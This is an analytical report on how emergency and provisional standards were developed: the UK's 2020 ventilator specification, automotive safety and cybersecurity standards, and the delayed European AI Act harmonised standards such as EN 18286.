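The MHRA revised its specification seven times between 18 March and 10 April. It added infection control, then a test protocol on 25 March and software safety on 26 March. That same day the government issued a production contract to a consortium around the small manufacturer Penlon, so companies were preparing to build machines while the requirements were still changing.

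The most important update came from intensive care wards, where doctors had learned by 10 April that covid-19 patients produced far more fluid in their lungs than other pneumonia patients, and that staff might have to suck it out every hour. Suction lowers the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, and these patients' lungs collapsed particularly badly. The MHRA therefore gave more weight to a test of whether a ventilator could hold that pressure during suction.

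Patients also stayed on ventilators longer than usual. As they recovered, they needed a machine that responded to their own attempts to breathe, which the simplest designs could not do. The MHRA left this feature as a "should" but announced that more of the machines would need it. Within four weeks, experience had undermined the original assumption that the NHS would need a large number of basic machines at once. A longer consultation in March could not have supplied this knowledge, because hardly any British doctors had it yet.

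The specification has some faults that came from haste. Its test protocol contains five tables of 36 settings each, and in every table four rows repeat an earlier row where the pattern calls for a slower breathing rate and more oxygen. These are almost certainly copying errors, and they remain in the last version. The entry for noise limits also still reads "TBC". The two faults probably didn't matter much, because the independent testers could vary the protocol, but a committee ballot would have had a good chance of catching both.

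### From 5,000 offers to four designs

The Cabinet Office ran the programme, known as the Ventilator Challenge. An official told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the programme pursued three routes at once: designing new ventilators, modifying existing products, and making more of the already approved models. More than 5,000 companies and individuals responded. A panel of clinicians, regulators and testing experts supported 17 participants and dropped them one by one as results came in.

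Only three of the 17 received orders. These covered four designs, all based on existing machines. Penlon's was an anaesthesia machine with parts removed. The Engineer's *Vital capacity Penlon ventilator push* reports that the company took out the unit that recycles anaesthetic gas because covid-19 patients did not need it. Penlon's consortium obtained MHRA approval in three weeks, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering.

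The National Audit Office reports that the Cabinet Office believed five other new products could have met the standard with more time. Hallett counts four further suppliers with clinically viable prototypes. The government stopped supporting them in May and June because it no longer needed them. MHRA had stopped accepting new applications under its *Coronavirus COVID-19 ventilator supply specification* (2020) by 28 April.

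The specification took one day and the approval took three weeks, but the ventilators still arrived late. When hospital admissions peaked in mid-April, the Challenge had delivered about 200.

| Date in 2020 | Target | Mechanical ventilators available to the NHS |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 13 April | Formal targets set on 15 April | About 10,900 |
| 30 April | 18,000 | About 11,500 |
| 30 June | 30,000 | About 24,000 |
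| 3 August | None | About 30,000 |

After the specification was ready, companies still had to convert car and aircraft plants, train staff and find components that other countries were also bidding for, which delayed production. By the end of June the Challenge had supplied about 12,300 ventilators, roughly half of those available.

The Ventilator Challenge cost £277 million, excluding VAT. Of this, £113 million, or 41 per cent, went on designs, components and factory capacity that the government did not use, because it had backed many designs before anyone knew which would pass. This included £11 million for a cancelled Penlon order. Including these costs, a Challenge ventilator cost £18,300 on average, less than the £22,300 that the health department paid for machines on the world market. The two programmes together cost £569 million.

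### What made the speed tolerable

The specification covered only one disease, treated in hospitals by trained staff. The health department also bought the Shangri-La 510S, a Chinese ventilator approved for a different purpose, moving patients. It did so partly because the machine's papers appeared to be in order. Clinicians advising on overseas purchases often had only marketing material to go on. One hospital trust found the machines "unusable as supplied" on 6 April, and the department withdrew them on 19 April. It recovered 70 per cent of the price. The Challenge's machines had fewer formal approvals at the start, but experts had tested them for the job they were to do.

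The MHRA authorised the new ventilators for exceptional use, and each had to carry a permanent label restricting it to the pandemic. Manufacturers with such an authorisation must report every month how many devices they have supplied and to whom, so the regulator could have traced a faulty batch. A design could stay in routine use only after ordinary approval. Penlon's machine obtained this approval, a European certificate that allows hospitals to keep it for up to ten years. Unlike the car industry's provisional documents, which lapse after a set number of years, the emergency authorisations were tied to the pandemic.

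Quick revision worked because the regulator was in daily contact with a small number of manufacturers. The same method worked poorly for masks and gowns, where thousands of suppliers had to follow the rules without such contact. Hallett found that successive guidance documents confused manufacturers, regulators and users. Regulators had cut the average approval time for masks from 12 weeks to about two, but later inspections took up much of the time saved. By 9 April 2020, about 4.5 million items were waiting in a warehouse for checks.

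The MHRA could also draw on many existing standards. Its ventilator specification refers to standards for alarms, gas hoses, software and biological safety, and BSI, which publishes British standards, gave manufacturers access to some of the important ones. Committees had done the slow work over decades, and the MHRA mainly had to decide what to leave out. Writing the specification so quickly would have been much riskier in a field without a mature standard to cut down.

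The small group that wrote the ventilator specification did not control the decisions made under it. Ministers, including the prime minister, encouraged officials to buy a new ventilator from Dyson, the maker of household appliances. The order depended on MHRA approval. The experts judged the machine less useful to clinicians than others, and Dyson received no contract. Hallett concluded that officials had upheld safety standards despite the pressure. If interested parties had captured the process, the Dyson decision would probably have shown it.

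### What patients never tested

The NHS hardly used the new machines. Around the April peak, covid-19 patients in England occupied 2,849 ventilator beds, and another 2,938 were empty. The official estimate of ventilators needed had fallen from 90,000 in early March to 17,500 on 24 March and 6,200 by 8 April, according to Wired-GOV's *Government "lost a crucial month" in "underprepared, slow" ventilators response*, which reproduces the findings of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. By mid-September the two programmes had sent only about 2,150 of their ventilators to hospitals, and the rest were in storage.

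The case is therefore weaker evidence for fast specifications than it first appears. The machines passed laboratory tests on artificial lungs, but few of them had to keep patients alive for weeks, which is when faults in design or training tend to appear. The National Audit Office explicitly gave no opinion on whether the ventilators were safe or effective. Hallett's favourable verdict is about how the regulators worked and does not rest on a study of patients. Penlon's later certificate is better evidence of quality, but it covers only one design.

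Luck also made the risk of a late start harder to see. Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee, told the BBC for its report *Coronavirus* that the country had been lucky that the worst case did not happen before the ventilators arrived. If it had, writing the specification quickly would have saved few people, because the factories would still have needed until summer to build the machines.

But the decision to hurry was reasonable even though demand later fell. In March officials were choosing between a basic ventilator and none, and machines that waited 18 months for normal approval would have arrived too late for that wave. Officials also cut back when the forecasts changed, which the *Boardman Review of Government COVID 19 Procurement* cites as good practice. Most of the money they lost was spent on insurance against a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

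Moonesinghe later recommended that engineers and clinicians prepare specifications for different emergencies in advance. Hallett adopted the idea in July 2026 and asked the UK's governments to commission such blueprints within a year. Regulators could then review the blueprints without a deadline, and companies could agree on who would be liable for faults. Negotiations over liability had delayed one of the Challenge's consortia. A blueprint could still need changes like those of 10 April, since nobody can predict how a new disease will affect the lungs.

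### Adapting approved products, and the difficulty for AI

Device standards and device approval are separate. The MHRA described the standards it listed as advisory, although regulators had designated many of them as ways of meeting legal requirements. The regulator decides whether a product may be sold and how much evidence to require.

The FDA's process for making that decision was one of five case studies at a series of workshops in 2022. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, draws lessons for AI from the case studies. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest, such as pacemakers, always need testing before and during clinical use. Many others can take a shorter route if they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which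 means that they have the same intended use and that any new technical features raise no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

Like adapting an anaesthesia machine, this rule saves time because evidence about the old product still applies to the new one. It also has two weaknesses. First, a manufacturer can make a long series of small changes, each acceptable alone, until the device differs greatly from the one that was tested, which the report calls "predicate creep". Second, comparing a device with an older one cannot remove a hazard that both share. For example, a new feeding tube with a Luer-compatible end was no more dangerous than the tube it replaced.

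Narayanan and colleagues concluded that equivalence would work poorly for AI. Developers often modify a model gradually after release, so the approved version soon no longer represents the current one well. Engineers also understand too little about how changes in training data or model size affect behaviour to rule out new concerns. Two systems that look equivalent in the laboratory may behave differently when people use them in different settings.

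If they are right, an emergency AI specification would not reliably have the advantage that all four ventilator designs had. A company could start from an approved model, but regulators could infer much less from that approval. The report recommended that US agencies match testing to risk, review AI systems that affect safety or rights at least once a year and after significant changes, and tell each other which changes should trigger a new test. It also recommended that NIST study how small changes add up, so that regulators could set thresholds for renewed approval.

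## Road vehicles: provisional documents, full standards and law

The MHRA kept its ventilator specification up to date by revising it every few days. The car industry uses a slower version of this method. A committee publishes a provisional document, manufacturers work with it for a few years, and the committee then writes a full standard. ISO's committees set their own pace when they did this for driving systems that misjudge the road, but for protection against hackers, a law came before the standard was ready.

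### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers faults in a car's electronics. Engineers who follow it work out what could happen if each function went wrong, rate the danger and set safety goals, for example that the brakes must not apply themselves at speed. They then design the hardware and software so that faults are unlikely to violate those goals. The method assumes the car is safe as long as everything works as designed.

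That assumption fails for systems that have to interpret their surroundings. The camera of an emergency braking system might mistake the shadow of a bridge for a stopped vehicle, making the car brake hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind. An engineer would find no fault, because no chip failed and the software ran as written. The system was not good enough at recognising objects in that light.

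The ISO subcommittee for vehicle electronics addressed this gap in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a provisional document known as ISO/PAS 21448. Engineers who use it sort traffic situations by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. They can reproduce a known danger, such as the shadow, on a test track and change the design until the car handles it safely. Unknown dangers are harder to deal with because only long test drives or simulations will reveal them.

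The document includes an example on how often an emergency braking system may brake without cause. Checking such a target takes a lot of driving. If false braking happens at random, test cars must cover about 300,000 kilometres without a single instance before a manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most one per 100,000 kilometres. A target of one per 10 million kilometres would take about 30 million kilometres of testing, and a change to the software may mean starting again.

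### From ISO/PAS 21448 to ISO 21448

The subcommittee wrote the PAS mainly for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of SAE's scale of automation, where the driver must watch the road at all times. From level 3 upwards, the car monitors the road for at least part of the journey. According to the PAS, manufacturers could also consider using it for these higher levels, but additional measures might be needed.

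ISO published the full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022 and withdrew the PAS the same month, three years and five months after publishing it. The main changes, according to ISO (2022), are that the full standard covers every level of automation from 1 to 5, gives more guidance, defines terms more clearly, especially how a hazard arises, and adds a clause on the period after customers start using a system. A manufacturer that looked for false braking before sale under the PAS must now also watch for such incidents on the road and deal with them.

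ISO lists these changes without giving reasons, so it is hard to tell which came from experience with the PAS. The subcommittee had already marked higher automation as unfinished in 2019 and probably planned to add it. The new definitions are better evidence of learning from the PAS, because a committee has little reason to rewrite its vocabulary unless readers have found it unclear.

In July 2019, six months after the early text came out, eleven companies including Audi, BMW, Baidu and Intel drew on it in a joint white paper on automated driving. The white paper covered levels 3 and 4, but the subcommittee had written the text mainly for lower levels.

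In June 2020 the UN body that writes international vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, on cars that keep their lane without the driver's supervision. It requires the auditors who assess these level 3 systems to be competent in ISO/PAS 21448. A binding rule thus relied on a provisional document that, according to its own text, might not be enough for level 3. ISO withdrew the document two years later, so the regulation as first adopted referred auditors to an obsolete text. The harm was probably small, since an auditor trained on the PAS could learn the full standard quickly.

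Level 2 systems, the PAS's original subject, got their own UN rule, Regulation 171, in 2024. Robotics & Automation News reported that BMW has obtained approval under the regulation for a motorway assistant that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. ISO has marked ISO 21448 for revision, according to its status page.

### Machine learning in cars

Both versions of 21448 mention machine learning, but a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with it in detail. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by an AI component's poor outputs or design errors, and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system is safe enough. It concentrates on established kinds of machine learning and does not cover in detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which today's driving systems depend on.

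This provisional document took three years and three months, nearly as long as ISO needed to turn PAS 21448 into a full standard. The project began in September 2021, according to ISO's *Road Vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, and ISO published the result in December 2024. The eight-week PAS ballot saves time on voting, but it did not make it easier for the experts to agree on what counts as evidence that a trained model is safe.

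The subcommittee is now splitting the subject into parts. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two further provisional documents. By 7 October it had registered both as projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to cover specific methods, including machine learning.

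PAS 8800 reaches its six-year limit in December 2030. The two new parts should be ready by then, because ISO's 36-month limit gives them until October 2029 to reach their final vote, or October 2030 with an extension. But PAS 8800 is mainly about machine learning, and that material belongs in parts that ISO has not yet started. If those parts are late, manufacturers could lose the guidance they use most and keep only the general requirements.

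### UL 4600: an argument instead of a test

By April 2020, developers of driverless vehicles in the United States had a full standard of their own, UL 4600. UL, a safety organisation best known for testing electrical products, published it about a year after its panel began reviewing a draft. The draft came from UL and Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that sold safety services to developers of automated vehicles. The voting panel included vehicle developers, suppliers, insurers, government agencies and safety advocates. Under the procedure of UL Standards & Engagement, UL's standards arm, only committee members vote, and ballots last one to two months. Outsiders may comment, and members can reconsider their votes after the committee responds to objections.

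UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. It sets no mileage target or pass mark. In the example of the shadow, the developer might claim that its car will not brake dangerously for harmless objects. The argument could be that the car brakes hard only if radar confirms what the camera detects, and the evidence would be test results for both sensors. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case has to address. Someone independent of the safety case's writers must assess it, and the developer must keep measuring whether its claims hold on the road.

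This approach probably made quick agreement possible, because the panel left each developer and its assessor to decide how safe a driverless car must be. As a result, two companies with safety cases of very different strength can both say they follow UL 4600. The drafting arrangement also gave a small company with a commercial interest in safety cases an early influence on the text. That is a reason to look for capture, but safety cases were already established in railways and nuclear power, and the panel could have rejected the idea.

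UL 4600 is voluntary. Aurora, which has run driverless trucks in Texas since 2025, drew on it for its safety case. UL has revised the standard twice. The third edition, in 2023, extended it to autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *2023 in Review* (2025). With three editions in three years, users got corrections as quickly as they would have from a provisional document, without anyone having to plan for an expiry date. ISO 21448 now also contains a framework for a safety argument, and the UN's work on rules for fully automated driving has relied on safety cases.

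### The Jeep attack and the law that followed

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A year later, after the company had fixed the critical vulnerabilities, the pair showed that an attacker could also have interfered with the car at high speed (Harde 2021, *Schutz vor Cyber-Attacken im Automobil*).

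SAE published J3061, a guide to vehicle cybersecurity, in January 2016. SAE's experts had probably started work on it before the Jeep attack, since six months is very little time to write such a document. J3061 adapted the step-by-step method of ISO 26262 to attacks, but it only made recommendations, and no law referred to it. In 2016 ISO and SAE agreed to write a full standard together, which became ISO/SAE 21434. Until it was finished, manufacturers had little guidance besides J3061. The 2019 PAS on driving systems, for example, did not cover hacking and referred readers to J3061 or the unfinished standard.

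The UN's vehicle regulators adopted Regulation 155 at about the same time, in June 2020, by 42 votes to none with one abstention, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In the EU it applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to every new car from July 2024.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text, requires two approvals. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. This system is the set of procedures it uses to find, assess and reduce the risk of attacks, from a car's development until the last one leaves the road. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval, for which the authority checks the manufacturer's risk assessment and tests whether a vehicle has the protections described.

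ISO/SAE 21434 explains how to do much of this, but it was still a draft when the UN adopted its regulation. National bodies voted on the draft between February and May 2020, according to ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2020), and the UN adopted the regulation a month after the vote ended. The draft attracted so many comments that the final ballot did not open until May 2021, and the standard came out on 31 August.

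### Complying without the standard

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) came out in August. Harde calculated that a manufacturer had to start its audit at the beginning of 2022, four months after publication, to be ready that July. The standard also covers only systems whose development or modification began after it came out, and most of the cars that needed approval in 2022 were already well into development by then.

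Manufacturers managed because the regulation did not depend on the standard. They had to satisfy an approval authority, but could use any convincing evidence. For vehicle types first approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have developed the car under a certified system only had to show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development.

The regulators also kept the two texts closely aligned. ISO and SAE submitted a comparison of their draft with the draft regulation in January 2020, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists among the negotiating papers. The UN forum, WP.29, then produced guidance for authorities and manufacturers, *Proposal for an interpretation document to support the cyber security UN Regulation* (2020), which matched the legal requirements to clauses of the unfinished standard. In March 2021, five months before the standard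 was final, Mackay, a General Motors engineer, called it "a safe attestation option" in *When 21434 and R155 ATT&CK* (2021).

The draft covered the electronics in the vehicle, but the regulation also covers the servers that communicate with cars on the road, so the German car industry association (VDA) wrote its own audit questionnaire, *Automotive Cybersecurity Management System Audit* (2020). Harde, who helped to write it, reports that the group started in 2018 and covered every requirement of the regulation. The group avoided references to the ISO/SAE draft because it expected the draft to change, and it took account of what Germany's approval authority wanted.

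The association had an interest in easy questions because its members would be audited, but the UN had already fixed the requirements, and the authority could ask for more. Suppliers benefited most, because they could answer one set of questions instead of a different set from each carmaker. On 23 August 2021, eight days before the standard was published, the testing company DEKRA announced in *Type approval for cyber security and software updates* (2021) that it was already auditing manufacturers.

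Approval authorities had to work out their own ways of judging the evidence. Italy issued its method on 29 July 2022, the month the duty began. Under the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), auditors score each checklist item 2, 1 or 0. A management system passes if it averages at least 1.7 with no zeros. With ten items, seven 2s and three 1s are just enough to pass, while six 2s and four 1s mean corrections and another audit. Any zero means failure. Chief auditors need at least 40 hours of training on the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434.

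An approval from one country is valid in the others, so a manufacturer could in principle look for the most lenient authority, much as sponsors look for a friendly standards body in Lerner and Tirole's model. To guard against this, the regulation requires authorities to share their methods at least 14 days before their first approval, so that others can object. Even so, *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024) found no uniform criteria for judging individual vehicles, because ISO/SAE 21434 lets each manufacturer decide which risks to treat and how. Publishing the standard earlier would not have solved this, because it prescribes a process without setting a level of protection.

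### Adoption and the cars withdrawn in 2024

The UN forum updated its guidance in June 2022 to match the published standard, ISO/SAE 21434. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, suggests using the standard to help manage suppliers. India, which has its own vehicle cybersecurity rule, also lets manufacturers use the standard as evidence, according to ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 189* (2024). Manufacturers thus adopted it largely because approval authorities in many countries recognised it, although no UN rule requires them to follow it.

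The law had a more visible effect when it reached older models in July 2024. Volkswagen stopped selling the Up and the Transporter T6.1 van in the EU, and Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan, the Boxster and the Cayman. Kaufmann (2024) reported in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* that, according to Volkswagen's brand chief, the company would otherwise have had to build in a completely new electronic architecture. A spokesperson said the van was near the end of its life and its successors were already on sale. Mercedes-Benz did not have to drop any model.

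Estimates of the regulation's effect differ. In July 2024 S&P Global Mobility checked nine models that the press had linked to the regulation and confirmed only five: the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT. It left out both Volkswagens, although Volkswagen blamed the cost of compliance. The firm estimated that adapting even a small, simple model could easily cost more than $1 million. Withdrawal is cheaper for a design that will sell in small numbers for another year or two.

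These withdrawals are weak evidence on whether the standard came too late. Engineers had designed the electronics of most of these cars before 2016, when few manufacturers considered hackers during design. Finishing the standard in 2020 would not have made the hardware cheaper to replace. The withdrawals also don't show that the cars were easy to hack, only that their makers gave up on proving they were secure. Fortune (2024) reports that Porsche can still sell its withdrawn models in markets without the rule, such as North America. There is little reliable evidence on whether approved cars suffer fewer attacks.

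Regulation 155 is still changing. Since January 2025 it has covered motorcycles and similar vehicles, with a transition period for types approved before July 2029. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN task force on cybersecurity proposed in May 2026 exempting ordinary household or business equipment from assessment if the vehicle only supplies it with power and it meets other cybersecurity rules.

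### Did the early documents expire on time?

J3061 was an ordinary SAE document with no expiry date, unlike the PAS documents:

| Early document | Published | Successor | Time until successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3061 | January 2016 | ISO/SAE 21434, August 2021 | 5 years 7 months |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | January 2019 | ISO 21448, June 2022 | 3 years 5 months |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | ISO 8800, parts 1 and 2 registered in October 2026 | Limit of six years, in December 2030 |

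Two completed replacements are too few to show whether the expiry date made the difference. For 21434, ISO and SAE had to reconcile their procedures and keep up with a regulation under negotiation, which would have slowed them anyway. PAS 21448 was replaced two and a half years before its deadline, so the deadline was hardly pressing, and the same subcommittee carried on working.

None of the three became permanent, but some choices made in a hurry have lasted. To fill the gap on audits, ISO published another provisional document, *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering* (2022), or ISO/PAS 5112. While ISO was drafting it, Harde noted that the sample questions in its annex largely matched those of the German association. ENX, an association of the European car industry, then based a certification scheme for suppliers on ISO/PAS 5112. Questions that a national trade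 association prepared as a stopgap in 2020 have therefore probably influenced audits well beyond Germany. Auditors use them to check whether a company has the right procedures, which is easier than checking whether a particular car is secure. Common criteria for vehicles were still lacking in 2024, but the German questionnaire had not set out to cover them.

The early documents did little harm partly because each was narrow. The 2019 PAS left the hardest cases, those at higher levels of automation, for later, just as WPA had left out AES. Manufacturers also had ISO 26262 for ordinary faults, and an approval authority could reject weak evidence. A provisional document is riskier when it is the only guidance available. PAS 8800 is closer to being the only guidance, because ISO 26262 offers little help with a trained model whose behaviour no engineer specified line by line.

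Car regulators could accept a draft, a trade association's questionnaire or a PAS as evidence because the decision was theirs. Under EU product law, by contrast, a Technical Specification from CEN-CENELEC creates no presumption of conformity. Companies could still learn what to do from a provisional document under the AI Act, but it could not give them the legal certainty they are waiting for.

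## The European AI Act standards: missed deadlines and shortened procedures

Companies that want legal certainty under the AI Act are waiting for standards that the Commission can cite. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them. By late October 2026 it had cited one, EN 18286 on quality management. By then CEN and CENELEC had shortened their procedures, and the EU had postponed the legal duties that the standards support.

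### Ten subjects

The request covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for those models and pointed to a code of practice instead.

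Software that ranks job applicants shows what the ten subjects mean in practice:

| Subject of the request | Example of a question a standard should help to answer |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Whom could a bad ranking harm, and how can the provider reduce that risk? |
| Datasets | Do the past applications used in training resemble those the software will rank? |
| Logging | What must the software record about each ranking? |
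| Transparency | What does the employer need to know to use the software properly? |
| Human oversight | Can a recruiter understand a ranking and overrule it? |
| Accuracy | How often is a ranking wrong, and who decides what counts as wrong? |
| Robustness | Does the ranking change if an applicant uses a different layout? |
| Cybersecurity | Can an applicant raise their score by hiding text in a CV? |
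| Quality management | Who in the company approves changes and handles complaints after sale? |
| Conformity assessment | How does an assessor check all of this? |

The European Commission asked for detailed specifications, including testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". Such specifications are harder to write for fundamental rights than for physical safety. A laboratory can measure whether a guard keeps fingers away from a blade, but before it can test whether hiring software discriminates, someone has to decide which differences between groups of applicants are unfair.

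### Two missed deadlines

The first deadline was April 2025, 23 months after the request. That was less than two-thirds of the average drafting time for a harmonised standard, even though the field was new. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. In April 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), which covers JTC 21's work, warned of further delays.

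On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one on the same ten subjects, due by 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC could not have met this deadline, because they had ten weeks and an Enquiry alone takes 12. None of the requested drafts had reached that stage. A September 2025 presentation by JTC 21, included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gave the deadline as August 2026, but the Commission's decision sets it in 2025. The presentation projected the first standards for the second half of 2026. The high-risk duties were then due to begin on 2 August 2026, so companies could expect most standards to arrive after the duties.

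JTC 21 told the Council that the standards were delayed because the subject was technically complex and new, the committee needed time to reach consensus among many interests, and many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. A committee with varied interests and new members is harder for one company to dominate, but the newcomers have to learn the procedure while using it, and more participants usually means more disagreements to settle.

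The law was also still changing when the Commission first requested the standards. That request was based on its proposal for the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council changed before adopting it in 2024. The Commission did not update the request until June 2025. JTC 21 could not avoid the problem by adopting existing international standards, because the Commission allowed this only where they were compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. CEN and CENELEC prepared to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but did not intend it to give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

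Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, and most of these explanations come from the organisations that missed the deadlines. But the history of EN 18286 supports the point about the law. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, its project began in October 2024, three months after the AI Act was published. By then, about 17 of the 41 months between the first request and the citation had passed. Even so, those 41 months were shorter than the average for a harmonised standard, which takes about 4.3 years to draft and cite. The deadlines were unrealistic, as they had been for EN 18031.

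### The October 2025 measures

As a first step, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, decided on 30 September 2025 that JTC 21 could not register new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested drafts had been through Enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. This saved experts' time without weakening any check on the drafts, but it delayed other projects, including some that the Boards accepted were responding to market demand.

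At a meeting on 14–16 October, the Boards went further and set out two exceptional measures aimed at making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures.

Under the first measure, a small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". In JTC 21's usual procedure, an editor proposes an answer to each comment on a draft. Experts who disagree can ask the working group to reconsider, and the working group discusses their requests at a meeting.

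The second measure let JTC 21 publish a draft without a Formal Vote if its Enquiry was positive. The committee would deal with the Enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

This second measure also changed the effect of an Enquiry vote. A national member that broadly supports a draft but wants a clause corrected can usually vote in favour and submit a comment. Under the October measure, a positive result could lead to publication with the clause unchanged, so a member that considered the correction urgent had a reason to vote against the whole draft. Skipping the later vote could therefore make the Enquiry vote harder to win.

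The November 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reports that some experts in the working groups objected to the measures. JTC 21's chair then worked with the group and project leaders on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. Experts had at least two reasons for concern. A few people would make decisions that a whole working group normally makes, and a standard with known faults could gain legal effect through citation.

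CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms. They said the drafting group would draw on existing experts, the working groups would still see each draft, and the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission stressed how urgent the "long-overdue" standards were.

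The reply is convincing about access but weaker about influence. Anyone could still comment in the Enquiry, but if the vote was positive, the comments might not affect the published text. The promise to start on the next version immediately would help only if that version came soon, and EN 18286 took 21 months from the start of its project to publication. Outsiders also found the work hard to follow, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

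### EN 18286: a failed Enquiry

A quality management system is a company's set of documented procedures and responsibilities. For the software that ranks applicants, these would specify who checks a new version before release, how the company monitors the product after sale and who reports a serious incident to the authorities. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, and EN 18286 explains how to build one.

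It was the first of the requested drafts to reach Enquiry, and its progress shows what the shortened procedure could and could not do:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | CEN and CENELEC approve the project |
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on the draft unanimously |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Enquiry; the draft fails |
| 2–6 March 2026 | Experts meet in London to discuss disputed answers to comments |
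| 11 June 2026 | Formal Vote closes; CEN and CENELEC approve the standard |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the final text |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites the standard |

The opening date comes from CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) and the last two from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Luxembourg's standards portal already listed EN 18286 as published in July.

According to the February 2026 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, the draft fell short on both voting criteria, the number of members in favour and their share of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments, about 23 for each of its roughly 55 pages. The failure on the first criterion shows that a few large countries did not defeat it alone. If all 29 EEA members, whose votes decide the result, voted for or against, at least 14 must have opposed the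 draft. Abstentions would lower that minimum.

The result was striking because the working group had approved the text unanimously three months earlier. Working groups consist of individual experts, but a national body votes on behalf of everyone it has consulted, including companies that had no one in the group. The October measure may also have contributed. Shortly before the vote, the Boards had decided that a positive result could lead straight to publication, so members with serious comments had good reason to vote no. It is impossible to say how many voted no for that reason without the members' explanations.

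The order of publication probably didn't help either. The draft referred readers to an annex of prEN 18228, the risk management standard, for more information on fundamental rights, but that standard was still a working draft. Although EN 18286 did not formally depend on prEN 18228, national members had to judge how a company should organise its work before they could read the requirements that work had to meet.

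### What the extra months changed

The project editor proposed an answer to every comment, and experts spent five days in London on those still in dispute. If the Formal Vote lasted the usual eight weeks, it opened in mid-April, so revising the text took about 12 weeks.

The catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes both the October 2025 draft and the later description of the standard's scope. The draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, but the later text leaves out improvement. It also adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector.

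The first change probably brought the standard closer to the law. The draft had followed general management standards, under which companies are expected to keep improving, whereas the question under the AI Act is whether they comply. The second change clarifies that the standard is not mainly meant for providers of low-risk software. The scope of JTC 21's draft on logging, transparency and human oversight already included similar wording about sectors, so the committee was probably also making its texts consistent. The scope is only a small part of a standard, and these edits do not show how much the detailed requirements changed.

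The shortcut never applied to EN 18286, which did not receive the required positive Enquiry. None of the other requested standards had been published by late October 2026, so JTC 21 had not used the shortcut for them. The committee also considered comments on EN 18274, a standard on the skills of AI ethicists that was outside the request. Although the draft was approved with comments in an Enquiry that closed in December 2025, the working group still scheduled a meeting in February 2026 to discuss the editor's answers. The standard was published by July.

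If EN 18286 had passed its Enquiry and gone straight to publication, it would have been ready about 20 weeks earlier. If the Commission had then cited it as quickly as it eventually did, the citation would have come around the end of May 2026, two months before the high-risk duties were originally due to start, which would have helped companies. But the published text would have been the October draft, and all 1,288 comments would have waited for a second edition. Once the EU postponed the duties, the extra 20 weeks did companies much less harm.

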